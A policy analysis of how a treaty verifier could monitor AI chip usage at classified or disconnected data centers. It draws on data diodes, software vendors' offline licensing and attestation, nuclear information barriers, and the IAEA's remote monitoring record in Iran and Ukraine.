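A data diode could replace the courier. In a typical design, a light source on the classified side shines through an optical fiber to a sensor outside. There is no light source outside and no sensor inside, so data cannot travel back. A site that installs a diode is no longer strictly air-gapped.

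The site would have to send records more than once, but even ten copies of the hourly summaries from 100,000 chips would need only about 1.1 megabits per second.

A diode transmits whatever it is given, including a model's weights, so the site needs a filter in front of the diode. Choosing a slow diode also helps. At 0.2 megabits per second, almost twice the rate the summaries need, a two-terabyte model would take about two and a half years to send.

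The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) requires a cross-domain solution, a system of filters and other controls, wherever a secret or top secret network connects to one in a different security domain. Traffic in each direction must have its own isolated path, and a diode on a secret network must pass a high-assurance evaluation. Staff must test the gateway at least every six months, and the directorate's assessors or their delegates examine top secret gateways at least every two years.

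The rules could still permit something close to continuous upload. Under Australia's data transfer guidelines, the trustworthy source that authorizes an export can be a person or an approved system, so software could check each record and release it within seconds. However, anyone planning such a link has to consult the Australian Signals Directorate and follow its directions, so a foreign verifier would get its data only for as long as the host country's intelligence agency approved.

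### How software vendors handle disconnected customers

Software companies already collect usage reports from customers that have no internet connection. Broadcom, for example, licenses VMware Cloud Foundation 9, its software for running private clouds, on the condition that customers submit usage data every 180 days.

At a disconnected site, an administrator generates a usage file, takes it to a computer with internet access and uploads it to Broadcom's website. The website produces a new license file, which the administrator takes back and imports. Connected sites send usage files automatically every day, according to Broadcom's *License shows expired status despite valid subscription*. A VMware blog post instead describes the process as clicking a button at least once every 180 days.

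If the customer doesn't report and update its licenses by the deadline, the software treats them as expired. The servers then lose their connection to the management system, and administrators can't start any workload operations.

Broadcom can enforce usage reporting without any connection to the site because the license already contains an expiry date. Broadcom's *Understanding License Expiration Date Discrepancies in VCF 9.0 Licensing 2.0* explains that after each usage report, the customer receives a newly signed file that extends the date. An AI chip could likewise stop working unless the verifier kept renewing its license. This would put strong pressure on the operator to report, but a government that feared a remote kill switch would be unlikely to welcome one that triggered automatically.

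Broadcom also makes an exception for sites that can't let any data out. Its *VCF 9.0 Licensing* describes private license files for customers that get Broadcom's approval. The software keeps working even if these customers never report their usage or their subscription expires. Their contracts may still require reports, and they must stop using the software if they don't renew, but the software doesn't enforce either obligation, so Broadcom has to rely on the contract.

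The precedent shows that carrying files by hand is practical, but it gives less assurance that the reports will be timely and accurate. A 58-day training run that began just after a report could end 122 days before the next one was due. The reports also measure licensed capacity, such as processor cores, rather than what those processors computed. Broadcom's *BSC Portal Reports Zero License Usage Despite Proper VCF Operations Reporting* describes a fault in which the company's website shows no usage for a disconnected site, even though the site's own software reports its usage correctly. A verifier would need to investigate such a discrepancy before treating it as cheating.

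Nvidia licenses some of its software offline too, including the software that divides one GPU among several virtual machines. A customer can run a license server with no connection to Nvidia, and an administrator brings in the license files by hand. According to Nvidia, files for recent versions are valid for three years after download. A machine on an air-gapped network can also use a license file stored locally. This system controls use through files that go in and eventually expire, so it is a weaker precedent for getting usage data out.

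### Checking a chip's firmware offline

Attestation is harder to do offline than licensing. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes software that checks a GPU's signed measurements on the customer's own machine. The software still contacts Nvidia to get the reference values for approved firmware and to check whether the company has revoked any certificates, and these requests fail on an air-gapped network. Intel, whose attestation service can use a local verifier for Nvidia chips, confirms that the verifier depends on both kinds of data from Nvidia.

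For air-gapped systems, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends Trust Outpost, an attestation system that runs at the customer's site and keeps copies of the data it needs. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it. The copied reference values are hard to falsify because Nvidia signs them, but the certificate data can go out of date. If the site refreshes its copy every 30 days, a key that Nvidia revokes the day after a refresh could still pass attestation for almost a month.

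A verifier could check a chip's measurements outside the facility, so the chip would never need a connection. The chip would sign its measurements and the verifier's latest random number, and the site would export the signed data with the usage log. The verifier could then check the signature using current certificate data from Nvidia. This would take days instead of seconds.

### Showing only a yes or no

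Sometimes a state can't release even the operation counts. Nuclear arms-control researchers faced a similar problem with warheads. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real weapon component, but detailed radiation measurements would reveal its design. The researchers' solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurement and shows only an agreed yes-or-no result.

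In August 2000, US scientists at Los Alamos showed a Russian delegation equipment that could check a classified plutonium component without revealing the radiation data. The equipment measured the component inside a closed container and showed the visitors red and green lights to indicate whether it met six conditions. These were the presence of plutonium, its isotopic mix, mass and age, the absence of oxide, and the symmetry of the object.

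A similar device at a classified data center could read all the chip logs and show a green light if no training run had exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. The parties would have to fix the question in advance, because a verifier who could keep changing the limit could use 20 yes-or-no answers to find the size of the largest run to within about a millionth of the range of possible values.

The demonstration did not settle how both sides could trust such a device. The host fears that the device will record or leak secrets, so it wants to build the device, or at least keep it after it has been near a warhead. The inspector fears that the host has rigged the device to show a green light whatever it measures. The inspector can test it on unclassified material, but a hidden switch might make it behave differently during the real measurement.

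Random selection reduces this risk. Suppose the host supplies ten identical devices, and the inspector picks one to use and takes the other nine apart. If the host rigs one device, there is a 10% chance that the inspector will use it and a 90% chance that the inspector will dismantle it. If the host rigs more than one, the inspector is certain to dismantle at least one of them. But this works only if the inspector can recognize a rigged device, which is difficult when the change could be inside a microchip. Building the device from simple, old components makes the inspection easier.

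If an information barrier for AI relies on the chips' own logs, tampered firmware can also feed it false records. Barriers for plutonium measure radiation, which the material emits whether or not its owner cooperates. Connecting an AI barrier to a power sensor like Kimpson's would give it a physical signal to measure too. The light could then show whether the sensor had detected training, without revealing when the site was busy.

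### Options for a classified site

The simplest option is to exempt classified computing altogether. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. In a treaty, an unlimited exemption would be a serious loophole, because a state could move a forbidden run to a military site. Twenty thousand of the chips in the treaty example would reach the 10²⁶ FLOP limit in 58 days.

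A limit on the number of exempt chips would make this much harder, because a thousand chips would need more than three years to reach the same total. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement is a partial precedent. It lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel, but the state has to tell the agency how much it has withdrawn. The verifier of an AI treaty would need to know how many chips each country had exempted, and would have to watch for several small sites working on one model.

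Scher and Thiergart suggest another way to restrict what a site can do without looking at its code. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to serve answers but not to exchange the results of training steps. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but very slow ones to everything else. Such a group would need about 25 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables, and better methods of training over slow connections could weaken the limit.

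A state could instead let its own cleared inspectors read the full logs live over the classified network and investigate anything suspicious without exposing secrets to foreigners. This might work well for a domestic law if the inspectors were independent of the agency they checked, which can't be taken for granted. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, objected that the Defense Department appeared not to have told Congress or the public anything about how it used its new AI tools.

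National inspectors provide much less assurance in a treaty between rivals, because the other side has to trust officials who work for the state it suspects. Verification may be easier between allies. Australia already labels some classified data as releasable to particular countries, so an ally's inspectors could perhaps read logs that a rival's could not.

Releasing only site totals exposes less but is useful mainly for small sites. If a site with 1,000 chips has a total of 3×10²⁵ FLOP for the year, those chips can't have completed a run above the limit that year on their own. At a site with 100,000 chips, ordinary permitted work would add up to more than the limit, so the total couldn't rule out such a run.

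The most intrusive option is to remove a random sample of chips for inspection. If the chips stored snapshot hashes, as in Shavit's design, they could provide evidence of past training without a network connection. But a state would have to be sure a chip from a classified machine held no secrets before letting it leave. It might insist on erasing the chip first, which could destroy the evidence, or on destroying the chip after inspection. An inspector could instead examine the chip in a guarded room at the site. The Chip Security Act similarly leaves room for audits of air-gapped data centers, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*.

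Governments have sometimes accepted visits of this kind at very sensitive sites. Shavit points out that Russia allowed random US inspections of its missiles under the START arms-control treaties, in return for assurance that the United States was obeying the same limits. But inspectors can count missiles without knowing what is on their guidance computers, whereas inspectors of AI chips need some evidence of what the chips computed, which may be the information the state wants to hide at a classified site.

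## How the International Atomic Energy Agency combines remote data with inspector visits

The IAEA has collected monitoring data both over networks and in person for almost three decades to check that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Cameras, seals and radiation detectors keep working at nuclear sites when no inspector is there. At some sites these devices send their data to the agency, which calls this remote data transmission, while at others the data stay on site until an inspector collects them.

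In both cases the aim is continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record since the last check. If an inspector counts 40 containers of spent fuel in March and 40 in June, somebody could still have opened one in April. A seal on each lid and a camera on the wall provide a record of the months in between.

### How the instruments work

Fournier (2016), in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*, describes instruments that deliver their data in very different ways:

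| Instrument | What it records | How the agency gets the data |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance camera | Still pictures, from one a second to one every ten minutes or more | Over a network, or on a visit |
| Electronic seal | When someone opened a fiber-optic loop, and for how long | Over a network, or on a visit |
| Metal cap seal | Whether someone has opened it | An inspector removes it and takes it to headquarters |
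| Mobile neutron detector | Radiation from a spent-fuel container in transit | The device stores the data, for up to eight weeks on battery power |
| Enrichment monitor | The share of uranium-235 in gas flowing through a pipe | Over a network, or from the device's own storage |

The cameras take still pictures instead of video because stills use less battery power and are easier to analyze. The interval between pictures depends on how fast someone could move the material. Enrichment plants need frequent pictures, but the interval can be longer in a storage facility where moving a container takes a crane. If the move took two hours, a camera taking a picture every ten minutes would record it 12 times.

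Software picks out the pictures that contain movement, and an inspector compares them with what the operator declared. The radiation detectors register changes that a picture can't show, and the pictures from the same minutes show what caused each change.

These instruments stay in the operator's building for months with nobody from the agency present, so they have to resist tampering. The camera's housing shows signs of any attempt to open it. Inside, a protected core holds the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the secret keys, and detects intrusion. Three layers of cryptography keep the pictures confidential and let the agency check that they are genuine. This protection works the same way whether the camera sends the pictures over a network or an inspector collects them on site.

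At a connected site, the data travel through an encrypted link to the agency's headquarters in Vienna or to a regional office. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a plan for developing its equipment, describes a small device that would sign the data at the site and encrypt the link, so some sites would no longer need a separate computer to collect the data. Each machine between the sensor and the signature gives someone another place to alter a reading. The usage readings in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence have this weakness.

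### From field trials to routine use

Engineers had most of the technology for remote monitoring by the mid-1990s. *Remote monitoring in international safeguards*, a journal article from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, described field trials under way but said that a lot of technical and policy work remained. It argued that monitoring across national borders could happen only under a cooperative arrangement.

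The US Energy Department set up demonstration systems with partner countries. Sensors triggered the recording, so reviewers had far fewer uneventful pictures to look through. Germany ran a trial for the IAEA at Ahaus, a commercial storage site for spent fuel in dry containers. The trial combined digital cameras, electronic seals and radiation monitors. The engineers' most important requirement was that genuine data reach headquarters without losses. They also had to deal with large volumes of data and delays in sending pictures.

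The IAEA began operating some remote systems in 1998, and by 2021 the network covered 148 facilities in 33 states. Those 33 are a small share of the states with safeguards agreements, but about 100 states with agreements have so little nuclear material that they qualify for simplified rules, and many of them would have nothing worth connecting.

The next table compares figures for 2018 from the IAEA (2020) with the IAEA's figures for 2023.

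| | 2018 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities monitored remotely | 137 | 165 | +20% |
| Days inspectors spent in the field | 13,612 | 14,302 | +5% |
| In-field verifications | 3,011 | 3,136 | +4% |
| Facilities and other locations under safeguards | 1,314 | 1,367 | +4% |
| Nuclear material, in significant quantities | 212,814 | 235,939 | +11% |

Remote monitoring spread, but field work also grew at about the same rate as the number of locations to check, so inspectors spent roughly ten days in the field per location in both years. According to the IAEA, field work then held steady in 2024, when the agency carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 locations.

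Inspectors have to do much of this work in person. In 2023 they collected 565 samples of nuclear material and 600 environmental samples, such as traces of dust that can reveal undeclared work. They also check whether a plant still matches its declared design. Under agreements called additional protocols, they can visit buildings where the agency has no instruments.

### What changes when the data arrive early

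Broken instruments are among the most common problems that remote data help with. Suppose inspectors visit a site every 90 days and its only camera fails at a random moment between visits. Without a remote link, the inspector finds a gap averaging 45 days. The agency can notice the failure within a day if the camera has a link, then send a technician or use the site's other instruments to cover the gap.

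The connected instruments send data on their own condition as well as on the nuclear material. Technicians in Vienna can therefore diagnose some faults remotely and replace parts before they fail, which saves some maintenance trips. The agency also uses the links to take inventory of its equipment, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Making fewer trips to collect data also reduces radiation exposure for inspectors and the facility staff who work alongside them.

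The agency reports that its surveillance, measurement and sealing systems exceeded 99.9% availability in the year to June 2025. This figure is one minus the ratio of failures to the number of times the systems were in use, not the share of hours in which they worked. It is still an impressive record for equipment in hot, wet or radioactive places, but even this failure rate would be a nuisance for chip logs. If one in every thousand hourly records from 100,000 chips went missing, the verifier would have 2,400 gaps a day to explain.

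Receiving data earlier also helps the agency meet its timeliness goals, because analysts can start work before the next visit. This matters a great deal for operations such as loading spent fuel into a container and welding the lid shut, since an inspector can't easily look inside afterward. The agency has built a Near Real Time System for such cases, starting with a fuel store at Chornobyl. The system compares instrument data with the operator's declaration, and the agency sends back a "proceed" or "hold" message within 2 to 48 hours.

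A similar arrangement might suit AI training. An operator could declare a large run and wait up to two days for clearance, about 3% of the length of the 58-day run in the earlier example. This would avoid China's objection to remote shutdown because the operator's own staff would hold back the run, but it would work only if the operator declared the run.

The IAEA has also taken longer than planned to extend the Near Real Time System to more facilities. It had scheduled versions for Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant and Finland's underground fuel repository by mid-2023. Two years later, the Finnish version was a prototype, and the agency was still developing systems for two Japanese facilities. Each system requires a detailed study of how material moves through the facility, plus software to match the operator's declarations to the measurements.

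The agency describes this kind of software as a bigger challenge than running the network. The data it receives each month doubled in three years to about one terabyte in 2021, mainly because newer cameras produce larger files. By mid-2025 the agency had approved image-recognition software at seven Canadian facilities, where the software substantially cut the time inspectors spend looking at pictures.

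A verifier of AI chips would reach this problem much sooner. One data center with 100,000 chips sending readings every minute would produce 58 gigabytes a day by the earlier estimate, or 1.7 terabytes a month, more than the IAEA received from all 148 facilities in 2021. Signed hourly summaries would need only about 36 gigabytes a month. However, a computer can check a table of numbers much more easily than a photograph.

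### The pandemic as a test of both methods

In 2020 and 2021, travel restrictions made inspections slow and expensive. Inspectors spent 2,136 extra days in quarantine in 2021, over 14% of their time in the field. The agency had to cancel or delay many trips.

The instruments kept recording while staff were unable to visit. According to the IAEA, all the facilities with remote monitoring continued to send data to headquarters, and staff recovered the data from the other facilities once they could travel. Both methods preserved the record, but only remote monitoring let the agency know straight away what was happening at a site.

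That is good evidence that any system should keep a full copy on site. It is weaker evidence that visits are unnecessary, because the pandemic also delayed maintenance and stopped technicians from extending the remote network. The agency credits its spare equipment and backup power with preventing serious losses. A longer interruption or a host that wanted the record lost would have been a harder test.

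### How much inspection effort it saves

Smartt writes in *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards*, a 2022 report from Sandia, that the use of remote data has grown rapidly because it has been shown to reduce inspection effort and cost. The size of these reductions is much less certain.

The agency estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010. A person-day is one inspector with access to a facility for up to eight hours. That saving equals about 2% of the days inspectors spent in the field in 2023, although the 2023 count also includes days without access to a facility. The estimate relies on the agency's own guess at how many visits it would otherwise have made.

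The saving is hard to find in the agency's yearly totals. A statistical model based on figures from 1980 to 2022 can separate remote data from other influences on inspection effort, such as the amount of nuclear material and the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants. In this model, each additional stream of remote data is associated with about 2.5 more person-days of inspection a year. The agency had about 1,790 streams in 2022, so the model, taken literally, implies that remote data added almost 4,500 person-days that year.

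The links very probably didn't cause this. The agency probably connects the busiest sites, where the workload is growing anyway. Inspectors may also use the time they save for other tasks at the same facility, in which case the total wouldn't fall even though inspectors got more done each day. The model has at most 43 yearly data points for eight explanatory variables, several of which rose together. A simpler version drops remote data because its effect isn't statistically significant.

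In the same model, a change in the rules has a much larger effect. Once the agency concludes that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it can inspect that state less often. Each additional state on this lighter schedule is associated with about 176 fewer person-days a year. This figure is also uncertain because there are few data points, but the direction makes sense. The schedule determines how often inspectors have to travel, so a data link saves a visit only if the rules allow the agency to skip one.

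Person-days also count only inspectors' time at facilities, not the work of technicians or analysts in Vienna, so moving work from the field to headquarters looks like a reduction in total work. The model can't measure whether safeguards became more effective. If remote data let the agency notice a problem a month sooner with the same number of visits, the model wouldn't show the benefit.

The data links seem to be a small part of the expense. The agency sought about €100,000 for a security check of its whole remote network and wants to repeat the check at least every two years. Its register of safeguards equipment lists about 55,600 items that together cost more than €259 million, including laboratory and computer equipment as well as field instruments. A verifier of AI chips that wanted its own sensors would likewise have to budget mainly for the sensors and the people who maintain them.

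### Conditions that states attach

A state has to agree before data can leave its territory. Many have agreed through an additional protocol, which gives the agency wider access than the basic safeguards agreement. Article 14 of the model text requires the state to permit transmissions from the agency's unattended devices. These transmissions must take account of the need to protect commercial secrets and any design information the state considers especially sensitive. According to the IAEA, 144 states had such a protocol in force in June 2025, and another 47 had a safeguards agreement but no protocol in force.

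The protocol leaves the agency and the state to settle the practical details, which can take years. The United Arab Emirates, which has a protocol, started its first power reactor in 2020, but the agency did not approve the routine use of remote data at the country's reactors until the year to June 2025.

Encryption is one of these details. In the European Union, Euratom, the regional nuclear authority, approved one brand of encryption equipment, and the IAEA adopted it there. Germany's support program helps test and install it. A host has an interest in this choice because the link starts inside its nuclear plants, so it can reasonably ask to check that outsiders can't read the data or use the equipment to break into the plants' systems.

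Some states and their national authorities also use the equipment themselves, supply cameras for joint use with the agency, and help write the software for reviewing the data. Sharing equipment and software saves money and lets the host know what the instruments record. But the agency must be able to check that its partner hasn't interfered with a shared instrument, especially when that partner belongs to the state under inspection.

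Smartt lists states' hesitancy, data security, and unreliable power and communications among the main obstacles to further growth. Small reactors in remote places may depend heavily on remote data because inspectors can't easily reach them, but their location can also make a dependable connection hard to get.

### When the data stay at the site

A state can accept modern monitoring without sending the data abroad, as Iran did in the 2015 nuclear deal. The deal provided for electronic seals that reported their status within nuclear sites, and for the automatic transfer of measurements to a workspace for inspectors at each site. Its text includes no reason for keeping the data on site, but Iran had good cause to distrust outside connections after the Stuxnet attack about five years earlier.

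An arrangement like this allows data to be collected quickly without leaving the site. An inspector in the workspace could read a measurement soon after an instrument took it. The arrangement requires more staff, and the host can end it by asking the inspector to leave.

Rokkasho uses a similar layout, though Japan generally cooperates closely with the agency. The plant can process 800 tonnes of uranium or 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the latter being about 1,000 significant quantities. According to Fournier, more than 20 monitoring systems with hundreds of detectors send data in real time over a dedicated network to an IAEA inspection center at the plant. The agency also shares a laboratory there, so inspectors can compare the readings with samples without waiting for a shipment to Austria.

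Where a site has no data link, inspectors carry the data to Vienna by hand. The agency has been working to store these files with the transmitted ones, so that an inspector can review both with the same software. An AI verifier could do the same with chip logs. If the signed records have the same format everywhere, one system can include both a classified laboratory that hands over a disc every month and a cloud company that uploads every hour.

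### How far the comparison holds for AI chips

Nuclear material is easier to monitor than computation. It is heavy and radioactive, and it moves through a plant along known paths, so a few dozen well-placed instruments can cover the exits. A picture of a container leaving a sealed store is evidence of a problem, whatever the operator says. A large training run also lasts long enough to show up in regular readings, but they show only that the chips are busy, as they would be during permitted work.

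The IAEA's monitors for research reactors are the closest nuclear equivalent to a usage log. A reactor that runs at a higher power than its operator declares may be producing plutonium. The agency measures the flow of cooling water and its change in temperature, then calculates the power as

power = mass of water per second × specific heat × temperature rise.

Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. Suppose each of the 100,000 chips in the treaty example draws one kilowatt, including its share of the server. The cooling system has to remove 100 megawatts, which takes about 2.4 tonnes of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the site performs 10¹² FLOP per joule, so reaching the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP takes at least 28 gigawatt-hours. With a heat meter on the pipes, the verifier could calculate an upper limit on the site's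 computing without reading anything from the chips.

This method is less informative for data centers than for reactors. The amount of plutonium a given type of reactor can make per unit of heat hardly changes over time, but newer chips perform more operations per joule, so the verifier has to know which chips are in the building. A data center can also produce 100 megawatts of heat by serving customers, so meter readings could show that an operator had falsely declared the site idle, but they couldn't distinguish training from inference.

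A bigger difference is who owns the equipment. The IAEA chooses most of its instruments, tests them for weaknesses, seals them and controls their keys. A chip's usage log would come from hardware that the operator owns, running firmware that the vendor wrote. The operator also has good reason to give its staff access to the chip, because its business depends on the chip's work, whereas nobody at a nuclear plant needs to touch the agency's camera.

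Nuclear engineers met a smaller version of this problem when inspectors wanted data from an operator's own instruments. One answer is secure branching, in which a device on the instrument's cable makes a signed copy of the signal for the inspector and lets the original continue to the operator. A trial at a working nuclear facility, which ended in March 2015, showed that the idea could be useful. The optical splitters in the Secure Gateway Device work on the same principle. In both cases, the inspector can trust that nobody changed the signal after the branch, but must still check whether the operator's equipment was sending accurate data.

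A verifier could copy the IAEA more closely by installing its own sensors, but the number of chips makes this expensive. The agency maintains 1,376 cameras worldwide, while a single 100,000-chip data center would need 12,500 sensors to put one on each eight-chip server. Monitoring the main power supply or the network gateway instead would require far fewer sensors but produce a less detailed record.

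The IAEA's experience comes mostly from states that promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons and accepted checks on all their nuclear material. The United States and China made no such promise. Like the three other nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they have voluntary agreements, under which they offer facilities and the agency applies safeguards at some of them. An AI agreement between the United States and China would need continuous access to sites that each considers vital, so both would have to accept much more than they do under nuclear safeguards.

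## What happened when monitoring was cut in Iran and Ukraine

The IAEA lost access to monitoring data in Iran and Ukraine in the early 2020s. In Iran, the agency's instruments continued recording for 15 months after February 2021, but the government kept the recordings, and there is no public sign that it ever handed them over. In Ukraine, transmission from two nuclear sites stopped for between six days and two months during the Russian occupation, and the agency later recovered much of the stored data.

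### Iran's recordings as a bargaining counter

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran let the IAEA monitor more than its basic safeguards agreement required. The agency had cameras in the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It also had a continuous enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a plant that made heavy water, which some reactors use. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021, Iran announced that it would end the extra monitoring on February 23, under a law meant to get sanctions lifted.

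Two days before that deadline, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, negotiated a temporary arrangement in Tehran, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). The instruments would keep running for up to three months, and Iran would hold the recordings. Iran's atomic energy organization said it would hand them over if the country got sanctions relief and erase them otherwise, according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington. Murphy (2021), in *IAEA says talks with Iran continue as monitoring deal set to expire*, compared the arrangement to a black box that collects data the agency can't yet read.

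A live upload would probably have served the agency worse than on-site storage at that point. Iran wanted to stop sharing this information, so it would presumably have cut any link on February 23, and the agency would have received nothing afterward. Because the recordings stayed in Iran, both sides could agree to keep the cameras on.

But the IAEA had no way to make Iran hand over the recordings. In May 2021 the two sides extended the arrangement by a month, and Grossi said the agreed erasure was "not going to happen", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA, Iran extend technical understanding until 24 June*. The day after the extension ran out, the agency reported that Iran had not replied to a letter asking whether recording could continue. Recording did continue, and inspectors serviced the equipment about every three months. An Iranian envoy said the agency would not see the camera data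 unless the 2015 deal was fully restored, according to Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data*.

In June 2021 an apparent attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there. Iran removed all four and showed them to the agency, but the destroyed camera's storage device was missing. In September inspectors replaced the storage media at every other site that needed it, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran does not abide by agreement on monitoring equipment*. Business Recorder reported in December that Grossi doubted the Karaj footage was really missing. Iran let the agency install new cameras at Karaj that month, but the agency could not be sure the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

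### How the stored recordings lost their value

On June 8, 2022, Iran told the IAEA to remove the extra equipment. Over three days, inspectors took down 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor and the flow meter. They stored the equipment and recordings at the same sites under IAEA seals. The seals could later show whether anyone had opened the storage, but they did not give the agency access to the recordings.

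The agency's reports became steadily more pessimistic about what it could still find out if Iran returned to the deal:

| Report | The IAEA's assessment |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | It might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment was back within three to four weeks |
| September 2022 | "Considerable challenges" would remain even if the stored recordings proved complete and accurate |
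| May 2023 | It could not re-establish continuity of knowledge and would need a new baseline |
| September 2025 | The loss was permanent |

The recordings lost value because the agency could calculate how many centrifuges Iran had only by adding all later production to an earlier count. Suppose Iran had 1,000 centrifuge rotors at the start and the stored recordings showed it making another 400. If the workshops could have made up to 600 more after the cameras came down, the total could be anywhere from 1,400 to 2,000. Each month without cameras widens that range, however good the earlier recordings are.

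A new baseline would be a fresh count of whatever Iran declared. The IAEA warned in May 2023 that it would be unable to rule out that Iran had previously made far more equipment than inspectors had observed.

Cameras returned to the workshops at Isfahan that month, about 11 months after their removal, but Iran kept those recordings too. In September 2023 the agency complained that it had seen none of its cameras' data since February 2021, according to Dawn. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026) mentions no later handover and says the agency can't provide any information on Iran's current stock of centrifuges.

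After monitoring was cut in 2022, the agency's inspectors still had regular access to Iran's enrichment plants under the basic safeguards agreement, though without the daily access on request that the deal had allowed. They continued to measure enriched uranium there, but lost track of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, which only the deal had covered.

### After the 2025 strikes

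Israel, later joined by the United States, attacked Iranian nuclear sites from June 13 to June 24, 2025. The strikes hit the Tehran Research Center and a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan. According to the IAEA, inspectors had stored cameras and recordings under seal at the research center and at two Isfahan workshops in June 2022. It is unclear whether those recordings survived.

The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and on July 2 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended that agreement on November 20. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again.

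Accounts differ on how much inspection took place between the two rounds of attacks. Security Council Report (2026), from an organization that follows the UN Security Council, says inspectors visited undamaged sites until February 2026. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that they had inspected only the Bushehr power plant since June 2025. The first account fits better with the UN nuclear agency's statement that the February attacks made it stop verification. Since those attacks, inspectors have visited only Bushehr, in June and September 2026.

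The agency's last figures for enriched uranium are good because inspectors had visited often just before the war. They were at the Fordow enrichment plant on June 10, 2025, and at the pilot plant at Natanz on June 11. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, when the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, or about 98%. A live data link could have added very little to the record of that stock before the attacks.

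The agency no longer knows where the uranium is. It has watched Iran's sites through commercial satellite images, and in February 2026 it told Iran that vehicles were regularly moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where some of the uranium had been stored. The images could not show what, if anything, the vehicles were carrying. By November, the agency had gone 17 months without checking material it normally aims to verify monthly.

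The IAEA also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the first attacks, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing started.

In November 2026, Iran said that talks on inspections couldn't proceed while the United States was threatening its nuclear sites. It also complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and told the agency to keep its data confidential. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran would have reason to keep inspectors out whether it feared another attack or was hiding uranium, so its refusal alone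 does not show which explanation is right.

### Broken links in Ukraine

Russian forces occupied the closed Chornobyl nuclear plant at the start of their invasion in February 2022. In early March the IAEA announced that it was no longer receiving remote data from its monitoring systems there, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *IAEA no longer receives remote data from monitoring systems at Chornobyl NPP*. The troops left at the end of March. IAEA inspectors and technicians visited on April 26 and 27, upgraded the systems and set up satellite links to replace the broken connection.

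In early May the agency announced that data from all its unattended systems at Chornobyl had been "fully recovered" (TASS, *IAEA says remote transfer of Chernobyl NPP monitoring data restored*, 2022). The statement mentioned the new satellite links separately, which suggests that the recovered data included recordings made during the occupation. If so, the instruments kept recording throughout the two-month gap in transmission, and the record is complete.

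The Zaporizhzhya plant, Ukraine's largest, was also under Russian control, though its Ukrainian operator, Energoatom, still worked with the agency. The plant's monitoring link failed twice that summer.

| Site | Gap in transmission, 2022 | Reported cause | Data from the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chornobyl | About two months from early March | Unclear, during Russian occupation | Apparently recovered in full |
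| Zaporizhzhya | May 30 to June 12 | Interrupted mobile phone service | Stored at the plant and sent later |
| Zaporizhzhya | June 25 to July 1 | Disrupted communications at the plant | Unclear |

The environmental group Bellona (2022) attributes the first Zaporizhzhya gap to Russian troop activity that interrupted service on Vodafone, the mobile network that carried the IAEA's data. Energoatom reported that the plant's servers had kept all the data, and that the IAEA confirmed receiving them once the connection returned. Energoatom dated the repair to June 10, according to Interfax's *Zaporizhzhya NPP restores remote data transfer to IAEA after 10-day interruption* (2022), while the IAEA gives June 12. Power Technology describes the cause of the second gap only as a disruption to the plant's communications.

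The IAEA knew right away when data stopped arriving. It reported that during the first Zaporizhzhya gap it was still receiving data from Chornobyl and Ukraine's three other working nuclear plants, so the fault was clearly specific to Zaporizhzhya. But the agency could not tell from the loss of signal whether a phone network had failed or someone had cut the connection to hide something. It needed the operator's help to find out and to restore the link.

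Restoring the monitoring did not remove the need for visits. Grossi insisted that inspectors still had to visit Zaporizhzhya, where they had not been since before the war, to verify nuclear material in ways that instruments could not.

Instruments in both countries stored data locally, but Ukraine's authorities wanted the agency to have the data, while Iran's wanted something in return. The Ukrainian cases are therefore good evidence that local storage protects a record from technical failures, but weaker evidence that it protects one from a hostile host, because there is no sign that Russian forces tried to destroy the recordings.

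### What a verifier of AI chips would hold on the last day

In the earlier treaty example, an operator with 100,000 chips secretly starts a 58-day training run and passes the legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on day 12. Suppose an inspector last visited the day before the run started, and the operator ends all cooperation on day 40, when the run has used about 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP.

| Arrangement | What the verifier holds on day 40 | Can it prove a violation? |
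|---|---|---|
| Hourly upload | About 96 million hourly records from the run | Yes, if the records are accurate and detailed enough to identify the run |
| Quarterly collection | Records up to the day before the run | No |
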